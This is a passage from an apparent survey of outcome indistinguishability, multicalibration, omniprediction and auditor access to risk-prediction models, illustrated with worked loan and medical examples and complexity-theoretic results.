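OI is modeled on computational indistinguishability, a concept from cryptography and complexity theory. Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm accepts data from one noticeably more often than data from the other. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a long one that efficient algorithms cannot tell from truly random bits.

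Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (2009), applied it to functions. They take any function g with values between 0 and 1, however complicated, and any family of tests f with values in the same range. They prove that there is a simulator h, with the same average as g, such that for every f in the family

|E[f(x)g(x)] − E[f(x)h(x)]| ≤ ε.

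The simulator combines members of the test family, and the number it needs grows in proportion to 1/ε², regardless of how complicated g is. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024) point out in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* that this inequality is the weighted form of multiaccuracy when g is p*, h is the predictor and the tests are groups. So there is always a multiaccurate predictor only modestly more complex than the groups, although finding it from data may be hard.

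The simulator may be far from g on most inputs, as long as the tests cannot separate the inputs where it is too high from those where it is too low. Take again a population split evenly between people certain to have the outcome and people certain not to, but suppose, as Dwork and colleagues do, that no efficient algorithm can guess who is who much better than chance. A prediction of 0.5 for everyone is then indistinguishable from Nature, even though it is off by 0.5 for each person. In pseudorandomness, a simple deterministic process usually stands in for a random one, whereas here a simple random model stands in for a Nature that may be deterministic and very complex.

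Trevisan and colleagues showed that simulators, unlike pseudorandom generators, cannot in general withstand tests that use much more computation than they do. For any circuit size, there is a function g that no simulator of that size can imitate against somewhat larger tests. Dwork, Lin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for multiaccurate predictors through leakage simulation, a problem in cryptography. The task is to simulate a few leaked bits about a secret so that no distinguisher can tell them from the real ones, which they observe is the same problem as no-access OI. Known lower bounds on the size of leakage simulators therefore rule out a general method for making multiaccurate predictors that are simpler than the tests.

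Dwork and Tankala (2025) got around this limit in *Supersimulators*. They proved that every randomized yes-or-no function has a simulator of moderate (polynomial) size that even polynomially larger distinguishers cannot tell from the original with a constant advantage, such as 0.01. In their proof, the size of the distinguishers depends on the function, below a fixed ceiling, instead of being set in advance.

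Fairness research has also led to results in complexity theory. The hardcore lemma, a classical theorem, states that if simple algorithms often fail to compute a function, there is a sizeable set of inputs on which they do hardly better than guessing. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan used multicalibration to divide the inputs of any function into a few large pieces, each with its own hard set. The size of each hard set depends on how evenly the function's values are split within that piece. The result does not assume that the function is hard overall.

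### Outcomes other than yes or no

Stating the requirement as a test allows tests that don't look like groups. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) describes a check that uses a classifier as the distinguisher, training it on held-out data to separate real outcomes from those the model generates. The tests can also compute the losses that result from decisions, in a variant called loss OI. Casacuberta and colleagues proved in October 2026 that loss OI is equivalent to a form of calibrated multiaccuracy.

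The test also extends to outcomes such as amounts of money or rainfall. One probability is enough to simulate a yes-or-no outcome, but an expected value may not be enough to simulate an amount. If the lender predicts what share of a loan a borrower will repay, an expected share of 0.5 could mean that everyone repays half, or that half repay everything and half repay nothing. In *Beyond Bernoulli*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2022) define several versions of OI that handle this ambiguity differently.

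The most demanding version, generative OI, requires a complete probability distribution for each person and draws the simulated outcome from it. Some model always satisfies this requirement, because the true distributions do, but specifying and learning full distributions can be difficult. Parametric OI uses a standard family, such as normal distributions, so the predictor supplies only a mean and a variance. If the family is wrong, parametric OI may be impossible to satisfy. For example, if borrowers repay either everything or nothing, a test that accepts only those two amounts will accept every real outcome and practically none drawn from a normal distribution.

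Existential OI applies when the predictor supplies only statistics, such as the mean. It requires that a single model with those statistics for each person pass every test in the family. *Beyond Bernoulli* shows why the model must be the same for every test. Suppose an outcome is never above 1/2 and is at most 1/4 half the time, and the predicted mean is 1/2. One test accepts outcomes up to 1/2, and a model that always gives 1/2 matches its acceptance rate. Another accepts outcomes up to 1/4, and a model that gives 0 or 1 with equal probability matches that rate. No model with a mean of 1/2 can match both, because matching the first rate requires always giving 1/2, which the second test never accepts. The true mean is at most 3/8, but neither test alone exposes the error.

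The match with multicalibration also requires extra conditions. *Beyond Bernoulli* restores it with a version called oblivious OI, which restricts the tests to those whose acceptance rate depends on the outcome's distribution only through the predicted statistic. The statistic must also "linearize", which means that its average over individuals equals its value for the pooled outcomes. This is true of means but not of variances. If one person is certain to get 0 and another is certain to get 1, each has a variance of 0, but their pooled outcomes have a variance of 1/4. Earlier work on calibrating variances had therefore compared only people with the same predicted mean. *Beyond Bernoulli* proves that some such step is necessary, because if the tests don't use the predicted mean, a predictor can pass while giving everyone a variance of 0, whatever the true variances are.

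### Outcomes that arrive in sequence

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, drop the assumption that people come from a fixed population. In each round, their algorithm receives some data, produces a distribution over possible outcomes and then learns the real outcome, which an adversary may have chosen. For each test, the gap is the sum of its values on the real outcomes minus the sum of its expected values on simulated ones. After T rounds, this gap is at most proportional to √T, so the average gap per round shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. No algorithm can achieve a better rate, because chance alone would typically produce a gap of about √T even if the outcomes came from the model's distributions.

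Earlier methods for outcomes with more than two values had to go through the tests one by one. Farina and Perdomo's algorithm efficiently handles certain infinite families of tests, such as all linear functions of a set of features. In one example, it predicts the next token, or piece of text, from the earlier ones. The tests apply linear weights to a numerical summary of the text so far, which could come from a fixed language model. If the weights and the summary both have length at most 1, the average gap after 10,000 tokens is at most 0.04.

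In another example, the algorithm forecasts each day's rainfall in all 50 US states together. The tests check the mean for each state and the correlation for each pair, so the forecasts must reflect that a storm in Massachusetts often reaches Rhode Island too. But each day's forecast puts all its probability on just 51 patterns of rainfall. A test for those exact patterns would immediately distinguish the simulated rainfall from the real rainfall, but the family contains only tests of means and correlations. Farina and Perdomo therefore do not claim that their distributions are close to the true ones, which may not exist because the data may be arbitrary.

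## Testers who can query the model or read its code

At the two levels of outcome indistinguishability described so far, a tester works from files and sees at most the prediction in each one. Dwork and colleagues also define two stricter levels, at which the tester can query the predictor or read its code. A predictor may have to be far larger to pass at these levels, and Dwork and colleagues argue from this result that auditors should be able to query the risk tools they examine.

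### Queries and code

Under oracle-access OI, the medical board from the earlier example receives a patient's file with a real or simulated outcome. It may then request the survival program's prediction for any patient, such as a similar one with a smaller tumour. It can also request the prediction for the patient in the file, so it can do everything that a board with sample access can.

Under code-access OI, the board receives the program's full code, so it can run the program on any query and analyse how it works. The code may still contain no information about p*. In the earlier example where outcomes are certain but no efficient algorithm can guess them, a program that returns 0.5 for everyone still passes, because reading its code doesn't help the board recognize real outcomes. Dwork and colleagues conclude that a model can be wrong and still pass every efficient inspection.

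An invented example shows what queries can add. Suppose half of a population are guarantors and the other half are borrowers. Whether a guarantor stays solvent depends on their record in a fixed but complicated way. Each borrower names a guarantor and repays exactly when that guarantor stays solvent. A predictor correctly predicts whether each guarantor stays solvent but gives every borrower a 0.5 probability of repaying.

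A test can take a borrower's file, query the predictor about the named guarantor, and accept if the borrower's outcome matches the answer. It accepts every real borrower, and borrowers are half of all cases, so it accepts 0.5 of real cases. Simulated borrowers match only half the time, so it accepts 0.25 of simulated cases. Its advantage is the difference, 0.25. Without queries, the test would have to compute whether the guarantor stays solvent, which might take too long.

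### Queries made in advance

In this test, the board chooses its query after seeing the file. In a weaker arrangement, the board may query the predictor as much as it likes and take notes, but it loses access before receiving a file with an outcome and a prediction. Dwork and colleagues call this "lunchtime" access, after attacks in cryptography where the attacker can use a device only until the real challenge arrives. They prove that these earlier queries add nothing to sample access.

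If the notes are t bits long, there are 2^t possible sets of notes. Each set can be built into a sample-access test no larger than the original test. A predictor that passes all of these tests also passes the one with the notes that the board took. The family of tests is 2^t times as large, but the number of samples needed to check a family grows with the logarithm of its size, so the notes increase the number of samples by an amount proportional to t.

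In the guarantor example, the board could write down the prediction for every guarantor in advance, but a test that uses the whole list has to be large enough to read it. The extra power of oracle access therefore comes from adaptive queries, which depend on the person in the file.

### How large a predictor is enough

Dwork and colleagues measure a predictor's size by the number of logic gates in a circuit that computes it. In the table, s is the size of the tests, ε is the largest advantage a test may have, q is the number of queries each test may make, and d is the number of bits in a person's record. O(·) leaves out constant factors.

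| Access | Size that is enough | Effect of one correction |
|---|---|---|
| None, or the prediction in the file | O(s/ε²) | Adds at most about 3s |
| Up to q queries | s · q^O(1/ε²) | Multiplies the size by about 2q + 1 |
| Code | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) | Raises the size to a fixed power |

The code-access bound applies to tests whose size is polynomial in the lengths of the record and the code. None of the bounds depends on how complicated p* is.

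All three come from the same procedure. It starts with a prediction of 0.5 for everyone, looks for a test with an advantage above ε, uses that test to correct the predictor, and repeats. Each correction reduces the mean squared distance from p* by at least 3ε²/4. This distance is at most 1/4 at the start, so the procedure makes at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, or 33 if ε is 0.1.

To apply a correction, the new predictor has to run the test twice, once with each outcome. With sample access, each correction adds two copies of the test and a little arithmetic, so after 33 corrections the predictor's size is at most about 100s.

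If the test makes queries, the new predictor must also answer them, using copies of the old predictor. It contains one copy for each query in each of the two runs, plus one to supply the prediction it corrects, for a total of 2q + 1 copies. If q is 10 and the starting size is s, the bound on the size after three corrections is 10,650s, compared with 10s for sample access. After 33 corrections, the bound is above 10⁴³ × s, so at this tolerance the theorem proves that a predictor exists but not that anyone could build it.

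Tests that read a predictor's code grow along with the predictor. If a test can be as large as the square of the code's length, each correction roughly squares the predictor's size. Over three corrections, a predictor of size 1,000 grows to about 10⁶, then 10¹², then 10²⁴.

The bound depends on how much computing the board can do with the code. If the size of the tests grows only as the square root of the code's length, the bound is O(s/ε⁴), because once the code is long enough, the tests are too small to read all of it. If the tests are just large enough to run the program q times, the bound is close to the one for q queries.

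### Predictors that fool larger tests

A test that reads a predictor's whole code must be larger than the predictor. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, observe that the code-access theorem therefore already contained their result on supersimulators, which are predictors that fool tests much larger than themselves. In their version, for any power k, tolerance ε and yes-or-no function of n-bit records, there is a size s between n and n^(k^O(1/ε²)) such that some predictor of size s fools every test of size up to s^k to within ε.

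The counterexamples of Trevisan and colleagues don't rule this out, because s can depend on the function. If a larger test succeeds at one size, the procedure uses it to make a correction and moves on to a larger size. The number of corrections is limited, so the procedure must reach a size at which no such test succeeds.

A large enough test can also do without access to the predictor, because it can contain its own copies. Dwork and Tankala note that a predictor that fools tests roughly q times its own size also satisfies oracle-access OI with q queries. But this only shows that such a test exists, and an auditor who has never seen the predictor's code could not write the test.

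### Why some predictors have to be large

Predictors of the sizes in the table can pass, but smaller ones might too. Dwork and colleagues prove that some of the growth in size is unavoidable for oracle-access OI, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. Their proof uses a longer version of the link between borrowers and guarantors.

The construction divides the population into m equal blocks. A person x in block j has the outcome f_j(x), where f₁, …, f_m are yes-or-no functions that take longer and longer to compute. Each block has its own test, and no test may have an advantage above 1/(100m).

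The test for block 1 computes f₁ and accepts people in the block whose outcome equals f₁(x). It accepts every real case from the block, so at least 99% of the block's simulated outcomes must also equal f₁(x). A prediction on the wrong side of 0.5 produces a wrong outcome at least half the time, so at most 2% of the block can have such a prediction. Rounding the predictions to 0 or 1 therefore gives the correct value of f₁ for at least 98% of block 1.

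The test for block 2 needs f₂(x), which would take it too long to compute from scratch. But Dwork and colleagues choose functions for which f₂(x) can be computed quickly from the values of f₁ for several other people. The test gets these values by querying the predictor about people in block 1.

The predictor could be wrong about exactly those people. The functions must therefore also allow the test to work out the value of f₁ for any one person, with probability at least 2/3, from its values for randomly chosen people, about whom the predictor is usually right. The test repeats this several times and takes the majority answer. It can then check outcomes in block 2 reliably, and a predictor that passes must be right, after rounding, for at least 94% of the block.

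The same argument leads from block 2 to block 3, and so on up to block m. Every test is quick, because the predictor does the hard part of the computation. But a predictor that passes all the tests can be used to compute f_m for anyone, so it cannot be much faster than the best algorithm for f_m.

### The hardness assumptions

Dwork and colleagues use clique counting for the functions. A clique of size i is a set of i members of a network who are all linked to one another. One can count these cliques by counting the cliques of size i − 1 among each member's neighbours, adding up the results and dividing by i, because each clique is counted once for each of its members. For example, in a network of four people who all know each other, each person's neighbours form three linked pairs. That makes 12 pairs in total, and dividing by 3 gives the number of triangles, 4. In the proof, each "person"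 is a network, and the outcome is a single bit calculated from the number of cliques.

The assumption is that even randomized algorithms need at least about n^(αk) steps, for some constant α above 0, to count the cliques of size k in a network of n members. An algorithm whose exponent grew more slowly than k would refute a counting version of the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture in complexity theory. Under this assumption, there are tests that take about n³ steps each, while any predictor that passes them needs about n^(αk).

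A sharper conjecture is that the best known clique algorithms are essentially optimal. If it is true, then for cliques of size 30 and a permitted advantage of 1/3,000, a passing predictor needs at least about n²⁰ steps, nearly as many as computing p* itself takes.

The result rules out a general guarantee like the one for sample access, where the predictor's size is a fixed polynomial in the size of the tests and 1/ε. It does not settle exactly how large the predictor must be, because the exponent grows in proportion to 1/ε in the lower bound and to 1/ε² in the construction.

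Dwork and colleagues also prove a version under the milder assumption that BPP ≠ PSPACE, meaning that some problems solvable with polynomial memory have no polynomial-time randomized algorithm. Under this assumption, there are outcomes and polynomial-time tests for which no polynomial-time predictor satisfies oracle-access OI. But in this version, the permitted advantage shrinks as records get longer, and the outcomes may take exponential time to compute.

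### Should auditors be able to query risk tools?

Dwork and colleagues say their results rigorously support the view that auditors need at least query access. Some predictor of size O(s/ε²) passes every sample-access test of size s, but in the clique example any predictor that small fails one of the query tests. An auditor who can query the predictor may therefore catch a faulty one that an auditor with the same computing power but only past predictions would miss.

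The auditor must therefore be able to query the model after seeing the records and outcomes, so a demonstration on cases agreed in advance would not be enough.

The theorem does not show how often queries would matter in practice. Dwork and colleagues designed the outcomes for the proof, which gives no reason to think that loan repayment or reoffending has a similar structure. The tests also work because their designers knew how each block was related to the one before, whereas a real auditor would have to discover any such relationship. The lower bound does not give a separate reason to demand the code, because it applies to code access only insofar as a board with the code can run it to answer its own queries.

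Practitioners also disagree about whether auditors need more than queries. A group of academics listed five limitations of audits that rely on queries alone. In mathbabe's *black box auditing is fine* (2024), an auditor whose company does such audits replied that all five points were wrong.

Some reasons for access are statistical and don't depend on any hardness assumption. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) reports experiments on how many samples an auditor needs to detect a gap between groups in a model's decisions. For one model, the auditor needed an average of 2,349 samples when seeing only decisions and 708 when seeing logits, the raw scores behind them. On an easier dataset, the average was 191 samples with decisions, 94 with scores and 77 with logits. These savings come from more detailed outputs, which an auditor can get without making adaptive queries.

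Auditors can also need fewer cases if they control the inputs. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) analyses audits in which the model's owner does most of the evaluation and the auditor checks it. If g is the gap that the audit must detect, the auditor needs on the order of 1/g² cases from a real population, but only about 1/g calls to a program that generates cases from random numbers the auditor chooses. For a gap of 0.01, that is 10,000 cases versus 100 calls, ignoring constant factors. Real borrowers and defendants don't come from such a program, so an audit of a risk tool would not get this reduction.

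Many auditors have less than sample access. *Access Denied* (2025) describes some who receive only tables of right and wrong predictions for each group, and others who have individual records and outcomes but no access to the model or its predictions. Researchers who audited a risk tool used by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement needed court orders to get individual records.

Testers with query access would still need such records, because every OI test compares simulated outcomes with real ones. Privacy is a reason to limit what auditors receive, but according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, anonymization can mask disparities, and auditors with incomplete data are more likely to underestimate them.

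## Which criterion a given use of predictions needs

If the lender uses predictor 2, (0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.6), and approves every applicant with a score of 0.5 or more, it approves the casual workers, whose scores average 0.7 but who repay at a rate of 0.3. Predictor 2 fails here because the lender chose applicants by their scores, and multiaccuracy does not require predictions to be accurate on average over sets chosen that way. The lender could still use predictor 2 to forecast how many of the 500 applicants in A would repay if all of them got loans, because it is multiaccurate.

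With predictor 3, (0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3), the same rule approves the steady workers, who repay at the predicted rate of 0.7. Calibration over the whole population guarantees that approved applicants repay at their average predicted rate for any cut-off, because a cut-off approves either everyone with a given score or no one with it.

But suppose the lender also uses the score to set interest, charging just enough to break even. If defaulters repay nothing, the break-even interest rate for a repayment probability q is 1/q − 1, or about 43% when q is 0.7. A-steady applicants repay with probability 0.8, so their break-even rate is 25%, while B-steady applicants repay with probability 0.6, so theirs is 67%. At 43%, the lender gains about 14 cents on each dollar lent to A-steady applicants and loses as much on each dollar lent to B-steady ones. The lender needs multicalibration to price both groups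 correctly at every score.

### One predictor for many losses

Correct forecasts do not guarantee good decisions. Predictor 4 gives everyone 0.5 and is multicalibrated on A, B and the whole population, but it can't help the lender choose between applicants. Omniprediction is a guarantee about the decisions themselves.

A loss function ℓ(y, t) measures how bad action t is when the outcome is y. Data scientists usually choose a loss first and then train a model to minimize it. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) object in *Omnipredictors* that the loss may not be known before training, or there may be several. A hospital might use the same prediction of heart disease to decide whether to prescribe daily aspirin and whether to perform cardiac catheterization, which carry very different risks. It might later use that prediction to decide on treatments that do not exist yet.

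A model trained for one loss may be of little use for another. In one example, each person has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the probability of the outcome is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the best rule predicts the outcome when x₁ is greater than x₂. If a false positive is nine times as bad as a false negative, the best rule predicts the outcome only when the probability exceeds 0.9, which means x₁ is more than nine times x₂. Someone who has only the first rule's yes-or-no answers cannot work out the second rule's answers.

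With the true probabilities, one predictor would be enough. For each loss, let k(q) be the action with the lowest expected loss when the outcome has probability q. In the umbrella example, k says to carry one when q exceeds 0.1. For the squared loss (y − t)², k(q) is just q. An omnipredictor lets users treat its predictions in the same way. For every loss ℓ in a family and every competing rule c in a class C, it satisfies

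E[ℓ(y, k(p(x)))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + δ.

The user needs no further data or training, only the function k for the loss at hand.

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues prove that multicalibration on C is enough when the losses are convex in the action and change by at most B when the action changes by one unit. Here C contains rules that assign each person a number, such as a decision tree's output. If the weighted multicalibration error is at most α, and each score equals the outcome rate at its level, then δ is at most 2αB. The squared and logistic losses qualify, as do losses that penalize the two kinds of error differently. If the larger penalty is 9 and α is 0.001, the user loses at most 0.018 more per person than with the best rule in C. The guarantee extends to weighted sums of the rules, with α multiplied by the total size of the weights.

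The proof compares the predictor with a rule c at one score level, where the outcome rate is v:

1. Replace c's actions with two averages, one over the people who had the outcome and one over those who did not. Because the loss is convex, this can only lower c's expected loss.
2. Multicalibration makes c nearly uncorrelated with the outcome at this level, so the two averages are almost equal. Replacing both with a single action therefore changes the loss very little.
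3. The best single action for people with an outcome rate of v is k(v), which is the action the predictor's user takes.

So c adds almost no useful information to the score. The guarantee still covers only the functions in the class. Predictor 4 does as well as any rule based on membership of A or B, but a rule based on employment does better.

Multicalibration on C does not guarantee decisions as accurate as those made by thresholding the rules in C. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues give an example with three independent yes-or-no attributes, each present in half the population. The outcome occurs exactly when an even number of them are present. Every weighted sum of the attributes is uncorrelated with the outcome, so predicting 0.5 for everyone is perfectly multicalibrated on these sums. Any decision based on that prediction is wrong half the time, while the rule "predict the outcome if at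 least two attributes are present" is wrong only a quarter of the time. The same example rules out a general guarantee for non-convex losses, because such a loss can apply the threshold itself.

If C contains every product of a group's indicator function and a rule, the theorem also applies within each group. The predictor then competes with the best rule for each group, and a doctor can use a different loss for each age group. The error bound grows as the group gets smaller. For rules with values between −1 and 1 and a group that is 10% of the population, 20α replaces α in the bound.

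### Splitting the requirement in two

The earlier work on calibrated multiaccuracy by Gopalan, Hu and colleagues reaches omniprediction by a different route, using simulated outcomes. If outcomes really came from the predictor's probabilities, the predictor would be p*, and no rule could beat the action k(p(x)). It is therefore enough that the losses look the same on real and simulated outcomes. Loss OI requires this for the difference

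ℓ(y, c(x)) − ℓ(y, k(p(x))),

whose average must be the same in both cases to within ε. On simulated outcomes this average is never negative. On real ones it is then at least −ε, which is the omniprediction guarantee.

Loss OI follows from two simpler conditions, decision OI and hypothesis OI. Decision OI requires the loss from acting on the predictions to be about the same on real and simulated outcomes. Hypothesis OI requires the same for the loss of each competing rule.

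Suppose the lender earns $35 on a repaid loan and loses $65 on a default, so lending pays when the probability of repayment exceeds 0.65. With predictor 2, the lender approves only the 250 A-casual applicants, who have a score of 0.8. These loans earn $3,750 on simulated outcomes but lose $11,250 on real outcomes, so predictor 2 fails decision OI. With predictor 3, the lender approves the 500 steady workers and earns $2,500 on both simulated and real outcomes.

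Calibration implies decision OI, because the action depends only on the score. For hypothesis OI, write ∂ℓ(t) for ℓ(1, t) − ℓ(0, t), the amount by which the outcome changes the cost of action t. Since ℓ(y, t) = ℓ(0, t) + y · ∂ℓ(t), a rule's loss on real outcomes differs from its loss on simulated ones by

E[∂ℓ(c(x)) · (y − p(x))].

This is the weighted multiaccuracy error for the function ∂ℓ(c(x)). Hypothesis OI is therefore multiaccuracy on functions derived from C and the losses, and these functions need not belong to C.

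If c takes only the values 0 and 1, ∂ℓ(c(x)) is a constant plus a multiple of c(x), so calibrated multiaccuracy on a class of ordinary groups that includes the group of everyone is enough for any bounded loss, convex or not. Predictor 3 satisfies it on everyone, A, B, steady workers and casual workers, so no policy of lending to exactly one of these groups can earn more than $2,500. Lending only to A-steady applicants would earn $3,750, but they are not one of the five groups. Multicalibration on the five groups would have led the lender to these applicants, because only p* is multicalibrated on those groups.

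### Why regression losses need only calibrated multiaccuracy

Rules with many possible values generally need a richer class, but there is an important exception. Generalized linear models are a family of statistical models that includes linear and logistic regression. Each fits a weighted sum of features by minimizing a loss of the form

ℓ(y, t) = g(t) − yt,

where g is convex. With g(t) = t²/2, this is half the squared loss, apart from a term that the action does not affect. With g(t) = log(1 + eᵗ), it is the logistic loss.

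The outcome enters these losses only through the term −yt, so ∂ℓ(t) = −t for every choice of g. The derived functions are the original rules with their signs reversed, so multiaccuracy on C gives hypothesis OI. Adding calibration gives loss OI for the whole family. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues also cover weighted sums of the rules. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most W, the error is at most the calibration error plus W times the multiaccuracy error. For the logistic loss, the best action is log(q/(1 − q)), which is unbounded as q approaches 0 or 1, so Gopalan, Hu and colleagues cap it, which slightly reduces accuracy.

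For the squared loss, loss OI amounts to Pythagoras's theorem. If h is any weighted sum of the groups, then in the exact case

E[(p* − h)²] = E[(p* − p)²] + E[(p − h)²].

If p is predictor 3 and h is the constant 0.5, the mean squared distance from h to p* is 0.05. This is the sum of the distance from p to p*, 0.01, and the distance from p to h, 0.04. Therefore, no linear model built from the five groups can be closer to p* than predictor 3.

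For squared loss, multiaccuracy is enough without full calibration, provided the average of p(x)(y − p(x)) over the population is also close to 0. Degree-2 multicalibration includes both conditions, so it suffices for squared loss, as Gopalan, Kim and colleagues proved.

Other convex losses can require more. For the fourth-power loss (y − t)⁴, ∂ℓ(t) contains t, t² and t³, so multiaccuracy on C may miss an error that affects the loss. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues construct a perfectly multicalibrated predictor that fails loss OI for this loss. It is still an omnipredictor, because omniprediction only requires that no competing rule do better than someone who uses the predictor. Loss OI also requires the simulation to predict correctly how much worse the competing rules do.

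Loss OI for all losses that change gradually with the action requires the class to include a group for each narrow interval of each rule's values. This works even if the losses are not convex, but searching the larger class may be much harder.

Dwork, Lin and colleagues later extended the approach from yes-or-no outcomes to outcomes with several categories, and to losses that depend on information about the person. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) extends the result for generalized linear models to real-valued outcomes, with calibration of the statistics that the losses depend on. It also gives an algorithm for all convex losses that change gradually. The algorithm's running time is exponential in roughly 1/ε^(2/3), compared with 1/ε in the previous bound, where ε is the permitted excess loss.

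### What multiaccuracy lacks without calibration

A weak agnostic learner finds a rule that has some correlation with the outcomes whenever a rule in the class has a substantial one. Correlation here means the share of people a rule classifies correctly minus the share it gets wrong. In *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, Casacuberta and colleagues prove that a multiaccurate predictor's scores may not supply such a rule, even though the predictor must reflect every group's average.

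The geometric idea behind their proof fits into four cells of equal size:

| Cell | Outcome | Prediction | In group S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | No |

The average prediction equals the average outcome both in S (2/3) and overall (1/2), so the predictor is exactly multiaccurate on S and on the whole population. A rule that predicts the outcome only for members of S is right in three cells out of four, a correlation of 1/2. But half the people with a prediction of 1 have the outcome, and so do half of those with a prediction of 0, so no function of the predictions does better than guessing.

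A correlation of 1/2 is the exact boundary. If some rule in the class has a correlation a greater than 1/2, an exactly multiaccurate predictor yields a correlation of at least 2a − 1. For example, a rule that is right for 90% of people has a correlation of 0.8, so the predictor yields at least 0.6, which is equivalent to being right for 80%. Casacuberta and colleagues show that below the boundary, the failure occurs for any reasonable class, provided there are functions that the class cannot distinguish from random ones.

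If a multiaccurate predictor is also calibrated over the whole population, rounding its predictions at 0.5 gives a correlation with the outcome at least as high as that of the best rule in the class, up to the tolerance. When a calibrated predictor's scores are far from 0.5, rounding them must classify most people correctly. Calibration alone would allow a prediction of 0.5 for everyone, but multiaccuracy rules this out when a rule in the class is correlated with the outcome. In the four-cell example, the predictions (2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0) satisfy both conditions, and rounding them recovers the rule based on S.

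Calibration also affects how large a set of hard inputs the hardcore lemma can guarantee. Suppose every rule in a class somewhat richer than C gets a function wrong on at least 10% of inputs. The lemma can then guarantee a hard set containing 20% of inputs. It can't guarantee a larger one, because guessing on 20% of inputs already produces errors on 10%. The sets may include inputs with fractional weights.

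Trevisan and colleagues' construction uses a multiaccurate predictor and weights each input by the distance between its prediction p and the function's value. It guarantees only 10%, half the optimum. Casacuberta and colleagues divide this weight by p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Among inputs with a calibrated score of 0.2, the function is 1 for a fifth and 0 for the rest. The original weights are 0.8 where the function is 1 and 0.2 where it is 0, an average of 0.32. Dividing by 0.8 raises them to 1 and 0.25, an average of 0.4, which is twice the error rate of always answering 0. The two values still have equal total weight, so guessing the more common one does not help.

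This construction reaches the optimal 20% if the predictor is calibrated and also satisfies a version of multiaccuracy that weights errors by the same factor. Researchers previously obtained the optimum from multicalibration, which required assuming the function was hard for a much richer class.

*On Learning, Fairness, and Complexity* (Casacuberta Puig, 2025) uses calibrated multiaccuracy to build classifiers that can decline to classify some people, and that choose these cases optimally both overall and within each group. But calibrated multiaccuracy can't replace multicalibration everywhere. For example, it doesn't guarantee results as good as those of a competitor who can pick a different rule from the class at each score.

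### When the population changes

A predictor may be used on people unlike those in the data behind it. A hospital's patients, for instance, may not resemble those of the country as a whole. The usual way to estimate an average outcome in the new population is to reweight the original data. Analysts first estimate each record's propensity score, the probability that it comes from the original population rather than the new one. If this probability is e(x), the record gets the weight

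w(x) = (1 − e(x))/e(x).

They must repeat this for every new population. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, show that a multiaccurate predictor can avoid the repetition. Analysts simply average its predictions over the new population's records. Assuming equal prior weight on the two populations, the error of this estimate is

|E[w(x)(y − p(x))]|,

with the average taken over the original population. This is the weighted multiaccuracy error for w, so the estimate is accurate if the class contains w. If the class contains only an approximation to it, the guaranteed error is at most that of propensity weighting, plus the multiaccuracy tolerance and a term for the mismatch. Kim, Kern and colleagues call their condition multicalibration, but they note that it is the weaker variant usually called multiaccuracy.

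Predictor 3 is multiaccurate on the five groups. If steady workers grow from 50% to 80% of applicants, still split equally between A and B, the true repayment rate and the average prediction both rise to 0.62. If instead 80% of A's applicants are steady workers and 80% of B's are casual ones, the true rate is 0.56 but the average prediction is 0.5. The average prediction matches the true rate in the first case because w depends only on employment, so it is a weighted sum of groups in the class. In the second case, w depends on the combination of group and employment, and the class contains no such function.

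Predictions can be correct on average but wrong at particular scores. If B grows to 80% of applicants and half of each group is still steady, the average prediction of 0.5 remains correct. But most applicants with a score of 0.7 now come from B, and the repayment rate at that score falls to 0.64. A lender with a cut-off of 0.65 would approve these applicants at a loss. Multicalibration on a class that contains w prevents this, because the reweighted errors then cancel at each score.

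All of this assumes that p* is the same in both populations, so that people with the same record have the same probability of the outcome. If a recession makes steady workers less likely to repay, no one can detect the change from records without outcomes, and none of the criteria protects against it.

Kim, Kern and colleagues tested the method on two US health surveys, using records from one to estimate 15-year mortality in the other. Mortality was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second. Weighting by propensity scores gave an error of 2.4 percentage points. A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, was off by 1.1 points, and post-processing the forest with their method reduced the error to 0.5. Post-processing cut the error from 6.0 points to 1.8 for people aged 18 to 24, but raised it from 0.5 to 2.2 for those over 75.

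Their second experiment, which used survey data on voting and exaggerated the differences between two samples, showed why the class has to match the change in population. A predictor corrected with decision trees had low error when a decision tree also described the change, but considerable error when a logistic model did. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, extend the theory to weaker assumptions and several source populations. They find that the relevant functions are those the correction procedure builds up over its successive steps, which can be a much richer collection than the class it starts with.

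### The weakest criterion for each use

The table gives the weakest criterion in the discussion above that is sufficient for each use. Tolerances still apply.

| Use | Sufficient criterion | What the class must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast a group's average outcome | Multiaccuracy | The group |
| Estimate the average after a population change | Multiaccuracy | The weight function w, with p* unchanged |
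| Know the outcome rate above a cut-off | Calibration over everyone | No other groups |
| Match the best yes-or-no rule for any bounded loss | Calibrated multiaccuracy | The competing rules |
| Match the best rule for squared loss | Multiaccuracy, with E[p(x)(y − p(x))] near 0 | The competing rules |
| Match linear and logistic regression with one predictor | Calibrated multiaccuracy | The features |
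| Match the best real-valued rule for all convex losses that change gradually | Multicalibration | The competing rules |
| Set a price for each score within a group | Multicalibration | The group |
| Keep scores calibrated after a population change | Multicalibration | The weight function w, with p* unchanged |

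## Choosing the groups, and what they cost in data and computing

A criterion applies only to the groups in its class, which is a reason to include as many as possible. The number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, which stays small even for very large classes. Computing time is usually the tighter limit, because a learning algorithm has to search the class for groups on which its predictions are wrong.

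### From a short list to every efficiently computable group

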